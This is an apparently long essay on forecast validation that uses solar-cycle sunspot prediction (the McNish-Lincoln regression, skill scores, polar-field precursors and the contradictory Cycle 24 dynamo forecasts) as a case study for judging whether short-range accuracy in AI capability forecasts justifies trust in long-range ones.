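# Does short-range accuracy justify long-range forecasts? Solar-cycle prediction and the validation of AI capability forecasts

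## Solar-cycle forecasts, AI capability forecasts and how forecasts are scored

The Sun's magnetic activity rises and falls over about 11 years. Around the peak, called the solar maximum, stronger radiation heats the upper atmosphere and makes the air denser at the altitude of low-orbiting satellites, so drag brings them down sooner. Satellite operators therefore want to know, years before launch, when the next maximum will come and how strong it will be, but routine forecasts cover a much shorter period. The Solar Influences Data Center (SIDC) at the Royal Observatory of Belgium keeps the official count of sunspots, the dark magnetic patches that mark an active Sun. Every forecast in SIDC's *Cycle forecasts* stops after 12 months.

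Like solar-cycle forecasters, people who forecast AI capabilities have a track record that covers a shorter period than the decisions that depend on it. They can check their forecasts against a year or two of test results, while governments and companies mostly want to know when much stronger systems will arrive.

### Why satellite operators need years of notice

*Solar Cycle Progression Updated Prediction (Experimental)* (Miesch, 2024), a validation document for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), cites the satellite industry as a notable example of a customer that must plan launches and operations years in advance. *Solar Cycle Prediction* (Karak, 2026) says the useful forecast span for space agencies and satellite companies is about a decade.

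Depending on solar activity, one satellite can last several times as long as another of the same design. Saltman, speaking for the satellite company GeoOptics in *Space weather can make it hard to predict satellite trajectories*, said that the company generally plans on five years per satellite, but that the actual figure could be as low as three years or as high as 10 or 12. The European Space Agency (ESA) plans for a range of solar conditions. For its EarthCARE mission, which it hopes to fly until 2034 or later, it ran simulations with high, middling and low solar activity, according to ESA's *Predictions of solar flux* (2025). This approach protects a mission only if actual solar activity stays within the simulated range.

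Solar activity in the current cycle exceeded the range that many satellite operators had planned for. An expert panel in 2019 expected a maximum between 105 and 125 on the sunspot scale, and the observed figure was 161, according to SIDC's *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024*. *Validation of Satellite Lifetime Predictions at Leonid Space* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that air density in low Earth orbit has been two to three times the level expected before the cycle. Leonid Space sells lifetime predictions, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but Shambaugh lists specific losses. Capella Space lost six satellites after their expected lifetimes fell from three years to nine months. NASA's four TROPICS satellites, which monitored hurricanes, re-entered the atmosphere in 2025, two and a half years into a planned nine-year mission.

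NASA's Swift telescope, in orbit since 2004, is a more recent case. The Sun was more active than expected, and NASA attributes the telescope's unexpectedly fast descent to a bout of solar storms that increased drag. Swift needed a rescue, so in September 2025 the agency signed a $30 million contract for a robotic spacecraft to catch the telescope and lift it (Smith, 2026, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*). The rescue craft flew in July 2026 but lost the reaction wheels that controlled its orientation, and the mission ended without raising Swift's orbit, as NASA (2026) confirmed in September.

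### The solar cycle and the sunspot number

A solar cycle starts at a minimum, when the Sun has few spots or none. According to Miesch, activity typically takes four to five years to rise to the maximum and six to seven to decline to the next minimum. Astronomers number the cycles from the one that began in 1755, and Cycle 25 began in December 2019.

Individual cycles differ widely from the typical one. In SIDC's table of the early cycles, the rise took just under three years in Cycle 3 and almost seven in Cycle 5. Cycle 2 lasted nine years from minimum to minimum, and Cycle 4 lasted more than thirteen and a half. The smallest maximum on record is 81.2, in 1816, and the largest, in SIDC's table of later cycles, is 285.0, in 1958. A forecaster who knows only that the Sun has an 11-year cycle therefore knows rather little about the next maximum.

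These figures are values of the sunspot number, which is a weighted count. An observer who sees *g* groups of spots and *s* individual spots records *k*(10*g* + *s*), where *k* is a factor that puts different observers on a common scale. Monthly averages of this count still jump about, so solar physicists smooth them over 13 months. If *R*ₘ is the average for month *m*, the smoothed sunspot number is:

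*S*ₘ = (½*R*ₘ₋₆ + *R*ₘ₋₅ + … + *R*ₘ + … + *R*ₘ₊₅ + ½*R*ₘ₊₆) / 12

The first and last months get half weight. SIDC's *Monthly smoothed total sunspot number* recommends other filters, many with better properties, for new work and keeps this one for continuity with past publications. This filter is still the standard for dating minima and maxima.

Because the formula needs six months of data on either side, the latest smoothed value is always six months old. SIDC could not compute the value for October 2024, which turned out to be the maximum, until it had the count for April 2025. The delay also makes published lead times ambiguous. A lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the date it is for. *The McNish and Lincoln Solar Activity Predictions* (Clette, Jain and Podladchikova, 2024) describes a method that forecasts 18 months past the last smoothed value, or 12 months past the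 present. Some other publications count from the last smoothed value, so their "six months ahead" is roughly today.

Smoothing makes the shortest lead times easy to forecast. One month past the last smoothed value, 96 percent of the weight in the formula falls on months that observers have already counted. That share drops to 54 percent at six months and zero at thirteen, and errors grow as it falls. *Forecast of solar activity based on mean-field dynamo model and neural network* (2024) gives root-mean-square errors for established methods at lead times counted from the last smoothed value. One of the best methods has an error of 3.1 at one month, 4.9 at six, 9.3 at twelve and 12.4 at eighteen. Another method's error rises from 3.4 to 17.6 over the same span. These figures come from work published in 2012, so they are presumably on the old sunspot scale, which gives smaller numbers.

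That scale changed on 1 July 2015, when SIDC replaced the whole series with version 2. The old series multiplied modern counts by 0.6 to match those of Rudolf Wolf, the nineteenth-century astronomer who devised the count. SIDC's *Sunspot Number Version 2.0* describes the switch to a later reference observer, Alfred Wolfer, which removed the 0.6 factor and so multiplied every value by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. SIDC also corrected errors in particular periods. According to *Solar cycle prediction* (2019), a new way of weighting spots had probably inflated the counts from 1947, and values for 1849 to 1864 needed to rise by 14 percent.

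The combined change therefore depends on the date. *Minima and maxima of sunspot number cycles*, from SPENVIS, a European reference for spacecraft designers, still has the older table, which lists the maximum of Cycle 1 as 86.5. It is now 144.1, higher by the plain factor of 1.67. The maximum of 1860 rose from 97.9 to 186.2, a factor of 1.9. After 1947 the net rise is only about 45 percent, and Karak multiplies forecasts from 2015 and earlier by 1.43 to compare them with the new record. Without this conversion, a forecast that was too high can appear too low. If someone in 2010 had forecast a maximum of 100 for Cycle 24, the forecast would look 16 too low against the official 116.4, but it converts to 143 on the new scale, which is 27 too high.

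### Three things to forecast about the Sun

A sunspot forecast can predict next month's value, the size of the coming maximum, or the date of that maximum. Success at one does not imply success at the others. *Maximal growth rate of the ascending phase of a sunspot cycle* (2022) distinguishes medium-term forecasts, made one to 12 months ahead, from long-term forecasts, which mainly concern the size of the next cycle.

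Next month's smoothed value is close to this month's, but the size of the maximum varies by a factor of three and a half between cycles, so forecasting it requires some information about the particular cycle. The date of the maximum is hard to predict because the top of the curve is flat. The smoothed number was 159 in September 2024, 161 in October and 157 in November, so an error of two or three units is enough to move the apparent peak by a month. Many cycles also have two peaks, and a small difference in height between them can shift the official date much further. Clette and colleagues cite work from 1990 in which a classical method predicted the size of most maxima reasonably well but could not reliably predict their dates.

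### Kinds of AI capability forecast

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do. The easiest to score are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. For example, a forecaster might predict the best score on a mathematics benchmark at the end of next year, and anyone can look up the actual score when that date comes.

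Other forecasters fit a trend line to past results and extend it. One widely used trend tracks the task-length horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Results from each new model test the next stretch of the line, but the part that covers tasks of months or years stays untested until models reach that level.

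Milestone forecasts give a date, or a range of dates, for an event such as AI taking over all of a software engineer's work. Each milestone happens at most once, and people may disagree about whether it has happened. Other forecasts give the probability of a distant event, such as AI causing a global catastrophe before 2100. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether 5 percent was a better forecast than 20 percent, and the forecaster may die before the outcome is known.

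### Hindcasts and calibration

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so forecasters also test their methods by computing forecasts of past events, called hindcasts. Knowledge of what happened can influence a hindcast through the data, the choice of method or the settings. In a rolling-origin test, forecasters limit this influence by making forecasts from many past dates, each using only the data that existed at that date.

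Solar hindcasts often fall somewhat short of that standard. Miesch tested NOAA's updated forecast on Cycles 6 to 24, using predictions made three, five, seven and nine years into each cycle. The method fits a standard curve to the observations so far, but the coefficients that set its general shape date from 2019, when all of those cycles were over or about to end. A strict test would have re-estimated them at each starting date. The use of version 2 of the sunspot record also introduces hindsight, since a forecaster in 1950 did not have it.

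Shambaugh's test of satellite lifetimes gives an idea of how much hindsight reduces prediction error. Shambaugh took 934 pieces of debris, rocket bodies and unidentified objects that came down between 1961 and 2024, and predicted each date from the object's state one year earlier. The typical error was 6.0 days using the actual solar activity and the object's actual drag properties. It rose to 18.6 days using actual solar activity but drag properties estimated from earlier tracking data. When solar activity was also forecast, as it must be for an operator predicting a future reentry, the error was 45.5 days, or 12.4 percent of the year.

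A forecast that gives a range or a probability also needs a calibration check. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and if their 90 percent ranges contain the outcome in nine cases out of ten. Shambaugh checked this by finding where each true date fell within the spread of simulated dates. In a calibrated system those positions are evenly distributed. If they pile up at the two ends, the ranges are too narrow. But Shambaugh also tuned the width of the spread on these same objects to make the positions as even as possible, so the result is a fit to past data and weaker evidence than a check on new cases.

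Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

### Baselines and the skill score

Comparing forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could apply, shows what the forecaster adds. Common baselines are no change, the continuation of a trend, and the average of past cases. For the Sun, that average can be the mean cycle, which is the average sunspot curve of all past cycles, aligned at their starting minima. Clette and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a new solar method has to quantify how much it improves on classical methods of this type.

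Skill is accuracy relative to such a baseline. The usual skill score is:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

A forecast can have small errors and still be less accurate than repeating the previous value. Suppose, ignoring the six-month delay, that a forecaster predicted the smoothed sunspot number one month ahead. The forecasts were 158 for October 2024 and 161 for November, and the true values were 161 and 157, so the errors were 3 and 4, about 2 percent. The no-change baseline repeats the previous month's value, which gives 159 for October and 161 for November, with errors of 2 and 4. The forecaster's mean squared error is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 and the baseline's is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, so the skill score is 1 − 12.5/10 = −0.25,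 where a negative score means the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

A second imaginary forecaster predicted the maxima of Cycles 23, 24 and 25 a full cycle ahead and missed each by 20. These errors are several times larger than the first forecaster's, but the baseline's errors are also several times larger.

| What the forecast is about | Forecast errors | Baseline | Baseline errors | Skill score |
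|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed number, October and November 2024 | 3, 4 | Previous month | 2, 4 | −0.25 |
| Maxima of Cycles 23, 24 and 25 | 20, 20, 20 | Previous maximum | 32, 64, 45 | 0.83 |
| Maxima of Cycles 23, 24 and 25 | 20, 20, 20 | Average of all earlier maxima | 1, 65, 18 | 0.74 |

The score depends on the choice of baseline, as the last two rows show. With so few cases, it also depends heavily on which ones are included. The second forecaster beats the average of earlier maxima in Cycle 24 but does worse than that average in the other two cycles. Without Cycle 24, the score falls from 0.74 to −1.5.

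### From short lead times to long ones

Shambaugh chose a one-year test period on the hypothesis that errors grow in proportion to forecast length, and left other lengths for later work. Most people who use forecasts make a similar assumption without stating it.

We use "transfer" to mean the inference that a method or forecaster that has been accurate at short lead times also deserves trust at long ones. In solar forecasting, this means trusting a prediction of the size and date of a maximum years away because the method did well in tests at 12 months. In AI forecasting, it means trusting a prediction of when much stronger systems will arrive because the forecaster was accurate over a year or two of benchmark results.

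## A 12-month sunspot method tested on 190 years of records

The sunspot record is long enough to test directly whether the short-range accuracy of one widely used method, McNish-Lincoln, carries over to longer ranges. Forecasters usually run the method 12 months ahead, but its formula gives a value for any later month, and those values can also be checked against the record.

The method comes from the US National Bureau of Standards, which wanted sunspot forecasts to help choose frequencies for long-distance radio. In *Prediction of annual sunspot numbers*, McNish and Lincoln (1947) forecast yearly averages one year ahead. Other researchers produced a monthly version in 1970. NOAA published forecasts from the monthly version until 2016, and its current forecast fits a standard curve instead. SIDC still issues forecasts from the monthly version. Clette and colleagues found no stated reason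 for the usual 12-month limit.

### How the method works

The forecaster first computes a mean cycle from Cycle 8, which began in 1833, and the cycles after it, leaving out earlier ones because their sunspot counts are less reliable. In the version that Clette and colleagues use, the mean cycle begins at a sunspot number of 9, reaches a broad peak of 170 in month 47 and falls to 17 in month 130.

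Next, the forecaster takes the latest smoothed sunspot number and subtracts the mean cycle's value for the same month. The forecast is the mean cycle's value for the target month plus a share of that departure:

forecast for month *p* = *M*ₚ + *k*(*S*ₛ − *M*ₛ)

Here *s* is the month of the latest smoothed value *S*ₛ, and *M*ₛ and *M*ₚ are the mean cycle's values for months *s* and *p*. The share *k* comes from a regression over past cycles:

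*k* = Σ(*S*ₛ − *M*ₛ)(*S*ₚ − *M*ₚ) / Σ(*S*ₛ − *M*ₛ)²

The sums run over all the past cycles in the average. If cycles that stood 20 above the mean in month *s* were typically 10 above it in month *p*, then *k* is 0.5.

McNish and Lincoln worked through an example for the start of Cycle 18, on the old sunspot scale. The observed value at the minimum was 7.5, which was 2.5 above the mean cycle's 5.0. For one year later, the mean cycle's value was 15.0 and the share was 1.2, so the forecast was 15.0 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 18.0. The share is above 1 because cycles differ little at the minimum and much more a year later.

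McNish and Lincoln also tried using several earlier years at once. For the fifth year of the cycle, they derived fifteen formulas from different combinations of preceding years. Some combinations fitted past cycles better than the previous year alone, but they thought it fallacious to pick the best-fitting formula for each year, because with so few cycles some formula will do well by luck. They used only the latest value, as does the modern version.

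Their own forecast for Cycle 18 peaked at 121. They compared it with a forecast of 133 by John Stewart, who had fitted a curve to the cycle so far. They expected their method to do better as the cycle developed, by the law of averages. Both forecasts were too low, though Stewart's was closer. SIDC now dates the maximum to May 1947, the month of their report, and puts it at 218.7, or about 150 on the old scale.

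The method did better in January 2024. The latest smoothed value available then was for June 2023, month 42 of Cycle 25, which the Australian Space Weather Forecasting Centre's *Observed and Predicted Solar Indices* (2026) lists as 125.3. The mean cycle is close to 170 at that stage, so Cycle 25 was about 45 below it. According to Clette and colleagues, the method forecast a maximum of 140, plus or minus 32, in August 2024. The actual value for August was 156.8, and the maximum was 160.9 in October. The forecast maximum was 21 too low, which is within the stated margin, and two months early. The method also forecast that the cycle would end in October 2030, 130 months after it started, because it in effect gives every cycle the length of the mean cycle.

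### How the error grows with lead time

Clette and colleagues obtained NOAA's original programs, rewrote them and checked that the new version gave identical results. They then ran it for every month from November 1833 to January 2023, producing 2,271 series of forecasts. Each series runs 13 years ahead, long enough to cover the longest cycle. They count lead times from the last smoothed value, which is six months before the day of issue.

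At six months, the forecasts stay very close to the record. The one large miss is the peak of Cycle 22, which the method put too high. At 24 months, some forecasts miss by more than 20 percent, and they tend to be too low for strong cycles and too high for weak ones. At 48 months, the method forecasts nearly the same curve for every cycle, whatever its actual strength.

The forecasts become so similar because *k* shrinks. It is close to 1 for the first month and usually falls below 0.3 after two or three years. By then the latest observation hardly affects the forecast, which is little more than the mean cycle.

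The root-mean-square error grows for about 40 months and then levels off near 38, which is the spread of past cycles around the mean cycle. Beyond that point, a forecaster would do about as well by ignoring the current cycle and using the mean cycle instead.

Measured by the skill score, most of the advantage disappears early. With the mean cycle as the baseline, and ignoring small-sample corrections, the skill of this kind of regression equals *r*², where *r* is the correlation between departures in the two months. McNish and Lincoln found a correlation of 0.73 between departures one year apart, which gives a skill of 0.53. A correlation of 0.3 gives a skill of only 0.09, or an error about 5 percent smaller than the baseline's.

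The figure of 38 also averages over quiet and active years, and the long-range error for the maximum is larger. The 17 maxima of Cycles 8 to 24 in SIDC's tables have an average of 186 and a standard deviation of 51. The mean cycle peaks lower, at 170, because it averages the cycles month by month and they peak in different months.

The errors average out to almost zero over all 17 cycles, but not within a single cycle. Clette and colleagues show that forecasts were too high for most of Cycle 14, which was weak, and mostly too low for Cycle 21, which was strong. Someone planning a satellite's fuel during a strong cycle would get forecasts that were too low month after month, and averaging them would not remove the error.

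*Multi-year forecasting of F10.7 and F30 solar radio flux* (2026) uses the same method to forecast the Sun's radio emission, a standard input to models of atmospheric drag, up to 84 months ahead. At a wavelength of 10.7 cm, the forecast error reaches about 22 solar flux units at a lead time of roughly 36 months and then stays within about one unit of that level. The paper describes this as near-constant forecast skill and concludes that a six-year forecast is not systematically worse than a three-year one.

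The conclusion about errors is correct, but a constant error is evidence of skill only if the baseline does worse. The sunspot test suggests that at these lead times the method's forecasts are nearly the same as the mean cycle. The error stops growing because solar activity stays within a limited range, which limits how far a forecast of the average can be from the actual value.

The radio study also tested how far ahead better knowledge of the present improves forecasts. It used the latest monthly observations to estimate the current smoothed value without the six-month delay, which cut the error in that value by about 40 percent. On average, the updated forecasts were more accurate than the originals for lead times of up to 30 to 35 months, and about as accurate after that.

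### Why the phase of the cycle matters

Forecasts made at different points in the cycle differ greatly in reliability, which averages over the whole record do not show. Clette and colleagues call a forecast usable if its calculated uncertainty is at most 20 percent of the predicted value. By that standard, forecasts made between months 18 and 65, from early in the rise to well into the decline, are usable for up to 50 months. Forecasts made in the first 12 months of a cycle are completely unreliable, and their usable range can be less than 10 months. The range is also short for forecasts made in the last two years, because the method fails at the next minimum.

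The usual limit of 18 months past the last smoothed value is therefore too short in the middle of the cycle and too long near its ends. Clette and colleagues suggest replacing it with a limit that varies with the phase of the cycle.

The figure of 50 months applies only to the most favourable starting dates, and it looks optimistic even for those. Through most of the cycle, forecasts from the mean cycle alone have an uncertainty of about 30 percent. Reducing that to 20 percent requires a correlation of about 0.75, but Clette and colleagues find that correlations usually fall below 0.3 within three years. The 20 percent tolerance is one standard deviation, so a forecast that meets it would still miss by more than 20 percent about a third of the time, if errors are normally distributed.

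Early forecasts fail because all cycles look much alike near the minimum. The forecaster then has to distinguish a coming maximum near 100 from one near 250 by a difference of two or three sunspot units. In the first nine months *k* can reach 4.5, so it multiplies small irregularities along with any real signal. *The Solar Cycle* (2015) adds that the forecast is sensitive to the date chosen for the minimum. Moving that date changes which month of the mean cycle the forecaster compares with the latest value.

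Forecasts made late in a cycle have a different problem because cycles vary in length. The minimum that ends a cycle usually falls between months 120 and 150, so the mean cycle at month 130 averages cycles that are still declining with others that have begun to rise again. SIDC's *Forecasts* warns that the method is unusable within about a year and a half of a minimum and cannot predict how long a cycle will last.

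Lantos (2006), in another paper titled *Solar cycle prediction*, examined how well the method predicted each cycle's maximum while the cycle was still rising. In nine of the 11 cycles from 13 to 23, the worst forecast missed by more than 30 percent. For Cycle 19, the strongest on record, the worst miss was 62 percent. Cycles of average strength were no easier to predict than others, which suggests that differences in timing and shape matter as well as size. In an earlier evaluation that Lantos cites, the forecast for Cycle 22 was still about 40 percent off a year before the maximum. At the time, most services that used the method published only six months of forecasts.

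In the radio study, the phase of the solar cycle sometimes affects forecast error more than lead time does. The table below gives some of the study's errors for the 10.7 cm emission, with lead times counted from the day the forecast was issued. The last column assumes a cycle of average length, about 130 months.

| Lead time (months) | Issued (months after minimum) | Error (solar flux units) | Where the target month falls |
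|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37–48 | 22 | Near the maximum |
| 10 | 109–120 | 5 | Near the next minimum |
| 40 | 1–12 | 35 | Near the maximum |
| 40 | 85–96 | 6 | Near the next minimum |
| 40 | 109–120 | 29 | Rise of the next cycle |
| 80 | 49–60 | 9 | Near the next minimum |
| 80 | 85–96 | 27 | Near the next maximum |

A forecast of a minimum made 80 months ahead can have less than half the error of a forecast of a maximum made 10 months ahead. The Sun is always quiet near a minimum, so almost any sensible forecast of one has a small error. These forecasts are useful to an operator who needs to know the likely drag in a quiet year. But their accuracy is not evidence that the method can predict a maximum 80 months ahead, and the last row shows much larger errors for those forecasts.

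*Multi-year forecasting of F10.7 and F30 solar radio flux* finds short forecasts most accurate when they start late in the decline, a period when Clette and colleagues consider the method unreliable. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measure error. Near a minimum the sunspot number is close to zero, so an error of a few units is a large percentage. The radio study reports errors in flux units, and the radio emission stays at about 65 units even when the Sun has no spots. Both studies find that forecasts of the maximum made in the first year of a cycle are very poor.

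### Later cycles in the test data

The main run of the test uses information that no forecaster could have had. Clette and colleagues calculated the mean cycle and the values of *k* from all of Cycles 8 to 24, to give every forecast the same statistical basis. A forecast dated 1850 therefore draws on the maximum of 1958, and also on the rest of the cycle it predicts, since that cycle is one of the 17 in the average.

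Including the target cycle makes the errors look smaller. At long lead times, where the forecast is essentially the mean cycle, leaving the target out would raise the error by one sixteenth, from 38 to about 40. At shorter lead times the effect may be larger, because the target cycle also helps set *k*.

Clette and colleagues also ran a stricter rolling-origin test, which used only cycles before each forecast date. They report that all their conclusions still hold, though some patterns are less clear. They publish figures only for the main run. A weakness of the stricter test is that its earliest forecasts rest on very few cycles. The method did not exist before the 1940s, so only Cycles 19 to 25 could show how it would have performed in real use.

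The radio study partly avoids the problem by leaving out the cycle it is predicting, although it still uses later cycles. Its errors also grow for about three years and then level off, so that pattern does not depend on including the target cycle.

### How many independent cases the test contains

Forecasts issued a month apart use almost the same data and cover almost the same period, so the 2,271 series are far from independent. At long lead times, the error depends on the target date and hardly at all on the month of issue. If the method underestimates the maximum of a strong cycle, dozens of consecutive forecasts repeat that mistake, and the test counts each as a separate error.

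McNish and Lincoln faced this problem in 1947, when they had 110 yearly values from ten cycles. They reasoned that the number of independent observations was between 10 and 110. Because values in adjacent years had a correlation of 0.73, they treated about a quarter of each value as new information, which gave them the equivalent of 27 or 28 independent observations. This effective sample size depends on the question. Each cycle has only one maximum, so the test by Clette and colleagues contains about 17 cases for the size of the maximum.

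The method's formula for its own uncertainty already counts cycles instead of months. With *N* as the number of past cycles, and σₛ and σₚ as their spread around the mean cycle in months *s* and *p*, the standard deviation of a forecast is:

√[(σₚ² − *k*²σₛ²)(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 2)] × √[1 + 1/*N* + (*S*ₛ − *M*ₛ)²/(σₛ²(*N* − 1))]

The first factor is the spread that remains after the correction. The second accounts for the small number of cycles and is larger when the current cycle is unusual. With 17 cycles, it adds 3 percent to the uncertainty for a cycle at the mean and 14 percent for one two standard deviations away.

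This uncertainty averages 1.3 times the error that Clette and colleagues measured in their main run. Some of that gap is expected, because the formula describes forecasts of a new cycle, while the test mostly forecasts cycles already in the average.

The number of cases also limits how precisely the long-range error can be estimated. If maxima are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation of 51 calculated from 17 of them is uncertain by about 9 either way. With 2,271 independent cases, the margin would be less than 1. The same limit applies to the results for each phase. Each cycle passes through month 18 only once, so there are only about 17 cases for judging the method from that month, however many forecasts start in nearby months.

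## Predicting a cycle from the Sun's polar magnetic field

The magnetic field at the Sun's poles is near its strongest at solar minimum, when the McNish-Lincoln method is least reliable. The next cycle's sunspots grow out of this field. Forecasters call it a precursor, meaning something they can measure now that is causally linked to an outcome years later. Measuring the polar field at minimum lets them estimate the next maximum about five years ahead.

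### How one cycle produces the next

The Sun's magnetic field is maintained by a process called the solar dynamo, in which the field alternates between two shapes. At solar minimum, the field runs mainly from pole to pole, like that of a bar magnet. The Sun's equator rotates faster than its poles, which winds the field lines around the Sun into strong east-west bands beneath the surface. Ropes of this field float upwards over months and form sunspots where they break through the surface, usually in pairs of opposite magnetic polarity.

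The spots then produce the next polar field. Most sunspot pairs are tilted, with the leading spot closer to the equator. As the spots decay, magnetic flux from the leading spots tends to cancel against opposite flux from the other hemisphere, while a slow flow of gas along the surface carries flux from the trailing spots to the poles. There it cancels the old polar field, around the time of solar maximum, and then builds a new one with the opposite sign. Solar physicists call this the Babcock-Leighton process, after the researchers who proposed it in the 1960s.

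The winding is nearly deterministic. According to Karak, the pattern of the Sun's rotation varies by less than 0.5 percent, so a given polar field should produce about the same amount of wound-up field each time. Rebuilding the polar field is much noisier, because it depends on each sunspot group's position, size and tilt. About 10 percent of groups have the wrong polarity and about 30 percent tilt the wrong way, and both kinds weaken the new polar field. In strong cycles, spots also appear farther from the equator and tilt less on average, so each one adds less to the polar field, which limits how strong that field becomes.

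The size of a cycle is therefore a poor guide to the polar field it leaves behind. The table below combines the polar fields listed in *Solar activity forecast with a dynamo model* (Jiang, Chatterjee and Choudhuri, 2007), a later value from *Solar Cycle Precursors and the Outlook for Cycle 25* (Upton and Hathaway, 2023), and SIDC's sunspot maxima on the current scale. The last polar field comes from a single observatory, so it may not be on exactly the same scale as the others.

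| Minimum | Peak of the cycle just ended | Polar field (microtesla) | Peak of the next cycle | Next peak divided by polar field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 157 | 250 | 233 | 0.93 |
| 1986 | 233 | 245 | 213 | 0.87 |
| 1996 | 213 | 201 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 2008 | 180 | 119 | 116 | 0.98 |
| 2019 | 116 | 126 | 161 | 1.28 |

Cycle 20 peaked at 157 and Cycle 23 at 180, yet Cycle 20 left a polar field twice as strong. The polar field matches the next cycle's peak much more closely than the previous one's, at least in the first four rows of the table.

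### Why the forecast reaches only one cycle ahead

A forecast of the cycle after next needs a polar field that does not exist yet, so it depends on the noisy step. Karak tested this with a record that combines direct measurements and older indirect evidence, and found that the polar field correlated strongly with the next cycle but had no significant correlation with the one after that. An earlier analysis of Cycles 14 to 22 found the same.

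Simulations broadly agree. In Karak's dynamo model with random fluctuations, the polar field is strongly related to the next cycle. How much memory of the polar field remains beyond that cycle depends on how strongly the simulated dynamo is driven. With strong driving, no useful memory remains. Karak thinks observations favour weak driving, which leaves some memory, but too little for a meaningful forecast.

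The noisy step also limits how many years ahead a forecast can reach. Choudhuri, Chatterjee and Jiang (2007), in *Predicting solar cycle 24 with a solar dynamo model*, argued that realistic forecasts of a maximum may never be possible more than seven or eight years ahead. Later work that Karak reviews fits this estimate. The growing polar field begins to correlate with the next cycle about two or three years before the minimum, and the maximum comes about five years after the minimum. Even a perfect version of the method would not give space agencies and satellite companies the ten years' notice they would like.

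### How good the evidence is

Observatories have measured the polar field systematically only since the mid-1970s, so in 2007 Jiang and colleagues could compare a measured polar field with the cycle that followed in only three cases. The points lay close to a straight line, but they acknowledged that three points are poor statistics. The 1976 point was also doubtful because Choudhuri and colleagues had read its value off a graph of noisy data.

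For earlier cycles, researchers use proxies, features that vary with the polar field, such as the number of faculae near the poles. *Calibrating 100 Years of Polar Faculae Measurements* (2013) describes faculae as bright points where the magnetic field dents the visible surface and exposes the hotter walls around the dent. Photographs from Mount Wilson in California show them as far back as 1906. In *Solar Cycle Propagation, Memory, and Prediction*, Muñoz-Jaramillo and colleagues (2013) joined four sets of counts using five-year overlaps and calibrated them against modern magnetic measurements. They reported that the facula count was strictly proportional to the polar field.

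The 2019 review *Solar cycle prediction* expressed more doubt. Polar fluxes calculated from the faculae did not match direct measurements well, and some cycles lay far from the expected line. Muñoz-Jaramillo and colleagues explained these outliers as cycles in which the two hemispheres differed strongly, and fitted four separate lines, two for each hemisphere. With only about ten cycles to divide among four lines, a good fit is much weaker evidence than it would be with a single line.

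A second proxy uses dark filaments, which trace the boundaries between regions of opposite polarity. Jiang and colleagues found that filaments correlated very well with the next cycle and faculae considerably less well. Most of the difference came from two minima, around 1923 and 1964, which were both followed by weak cycles. The filaments indicate that the polar field was weak at both minima, as the theory requires, but the facula counts were fairly high. Jiang and colleagues thought that better measurements would probably have moved these two outliers towards the line, but added that we will probably never know. If researchers prefer the filament record because it fits the theory, they can no longer use that fit as independent support for the theory.

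### Two opposite forecasts of Cycle 24

Cycle 24 was the first that researchers forecast with detailed dynamo models, and the first two forecasts contradicted each other. *Predicting the strength of solar cycle 24 using a flux-transport dynamo-based tool* (Dikpati, de Toma and Gilman, 2006) forecast a peak 30 to 50 percent higher than that of Cycle 23, or 234 to 270 on the current scale. Choudhuri and colleagues expected a peak about 35 percent lower than Cycle 23's, or 117. The observed maximum was 116.

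Both groups modelled the same basic loop, but they disagreed about how the Sun stores and passes on its magnetic field. Dikpati (2008) later estimated, in *Predicting cycle 24 using various dynamo-based tools*, that the internal circulation takes about 20 years to carry the field from the surface at middle latitudes to the same latitudes at the bottom of the convection zone, the Sun's churning outer layer. On that estimate, fields from up to three earlier cycles help set the strength of the next one. Dikpati also doubted that a weak field at the visible poles implies a weak field below the surface, because that depends on the field's shape there.

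Dikpati's group needed data from long before polar measurements began, so it calculated the polar field from the recorded areas of sunspots. This calculation assumes that more sunspots reliably produce more polar field. Choudhuri and colleagues objected that this step is random and that the method "should in principle not work". They put the measured polar field into their model instead.

Their procedure was simple. They treated the polar field of 1996, about 200 microtesla, as typical, and divided each measured field by it. This gave factors of 1.25, 1.23, 1.0 and 0.60 for the four minima from 1976. They ran the model to a minimum, multiplied the field in its upper layers by the factor for that year, and then ran it to the next minimum. The very low last factor produced a weak Cycle 24. An even simpler rule multiplies the polar field by a constant:

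next maximum = *k* × polar field at minimum

The average ratio for the first three cases in the table is 0.90, so this rule gives 107 for Cycle 24. The dynamo model's prediction was slightly closer to the observed peak, but nearly all the information was in the polar measurement.

The group whose forecast was wrong had matched past cycles much better. In the 2008 paper, Dikpati reports a correlation of 0.987 between the model's results and the observed peaks of Cycles 16 to 23. The correlation excludes Cycles 12 to 15, when the model was still filling with magnetic field and the fit was worse. Choudhuri and colleagues could test only Cycles 21 to 23. They described the fit as extremely good but gave no correlation, and they had scaled the model's output to match the observations. Even with this scaling, their simulated Cycle 23 was stronger than the real one.

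### Why the close fit to past cycles was misleading

Cameron and Schüssler (2007), in *Solar cycle prediction using precursors and flux transport models*, showed how information about the next cycle could have entered such a hindcast. They built a much simpler model of the surface field and prepared its data as Dikpati's group had. The flux that crossed the equator in this model correlated with the size of the next cycle at 0.90, and some tuning raised this to 0.95.

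That accuracy probably came from the dates of the minima. Successive cycles overlap, and strong cycles rise faster than weak ones. When a strong cycle is coming, its early spots soon outnumber the last spots of the old cycle, so the minimum arrives earlier. The old cycle has had less time to fade, so activity three years before the minimum is higher. Dikpati's group stretched or compressed each past cycle between its minima to a standard length of 10.75 years, and assumed that sunspots moved steadily from 35 degrees of latitude to 5 degrees over that period. An early minimum therefore placed more activity near the equator, where it has the largest effect on the polar field.

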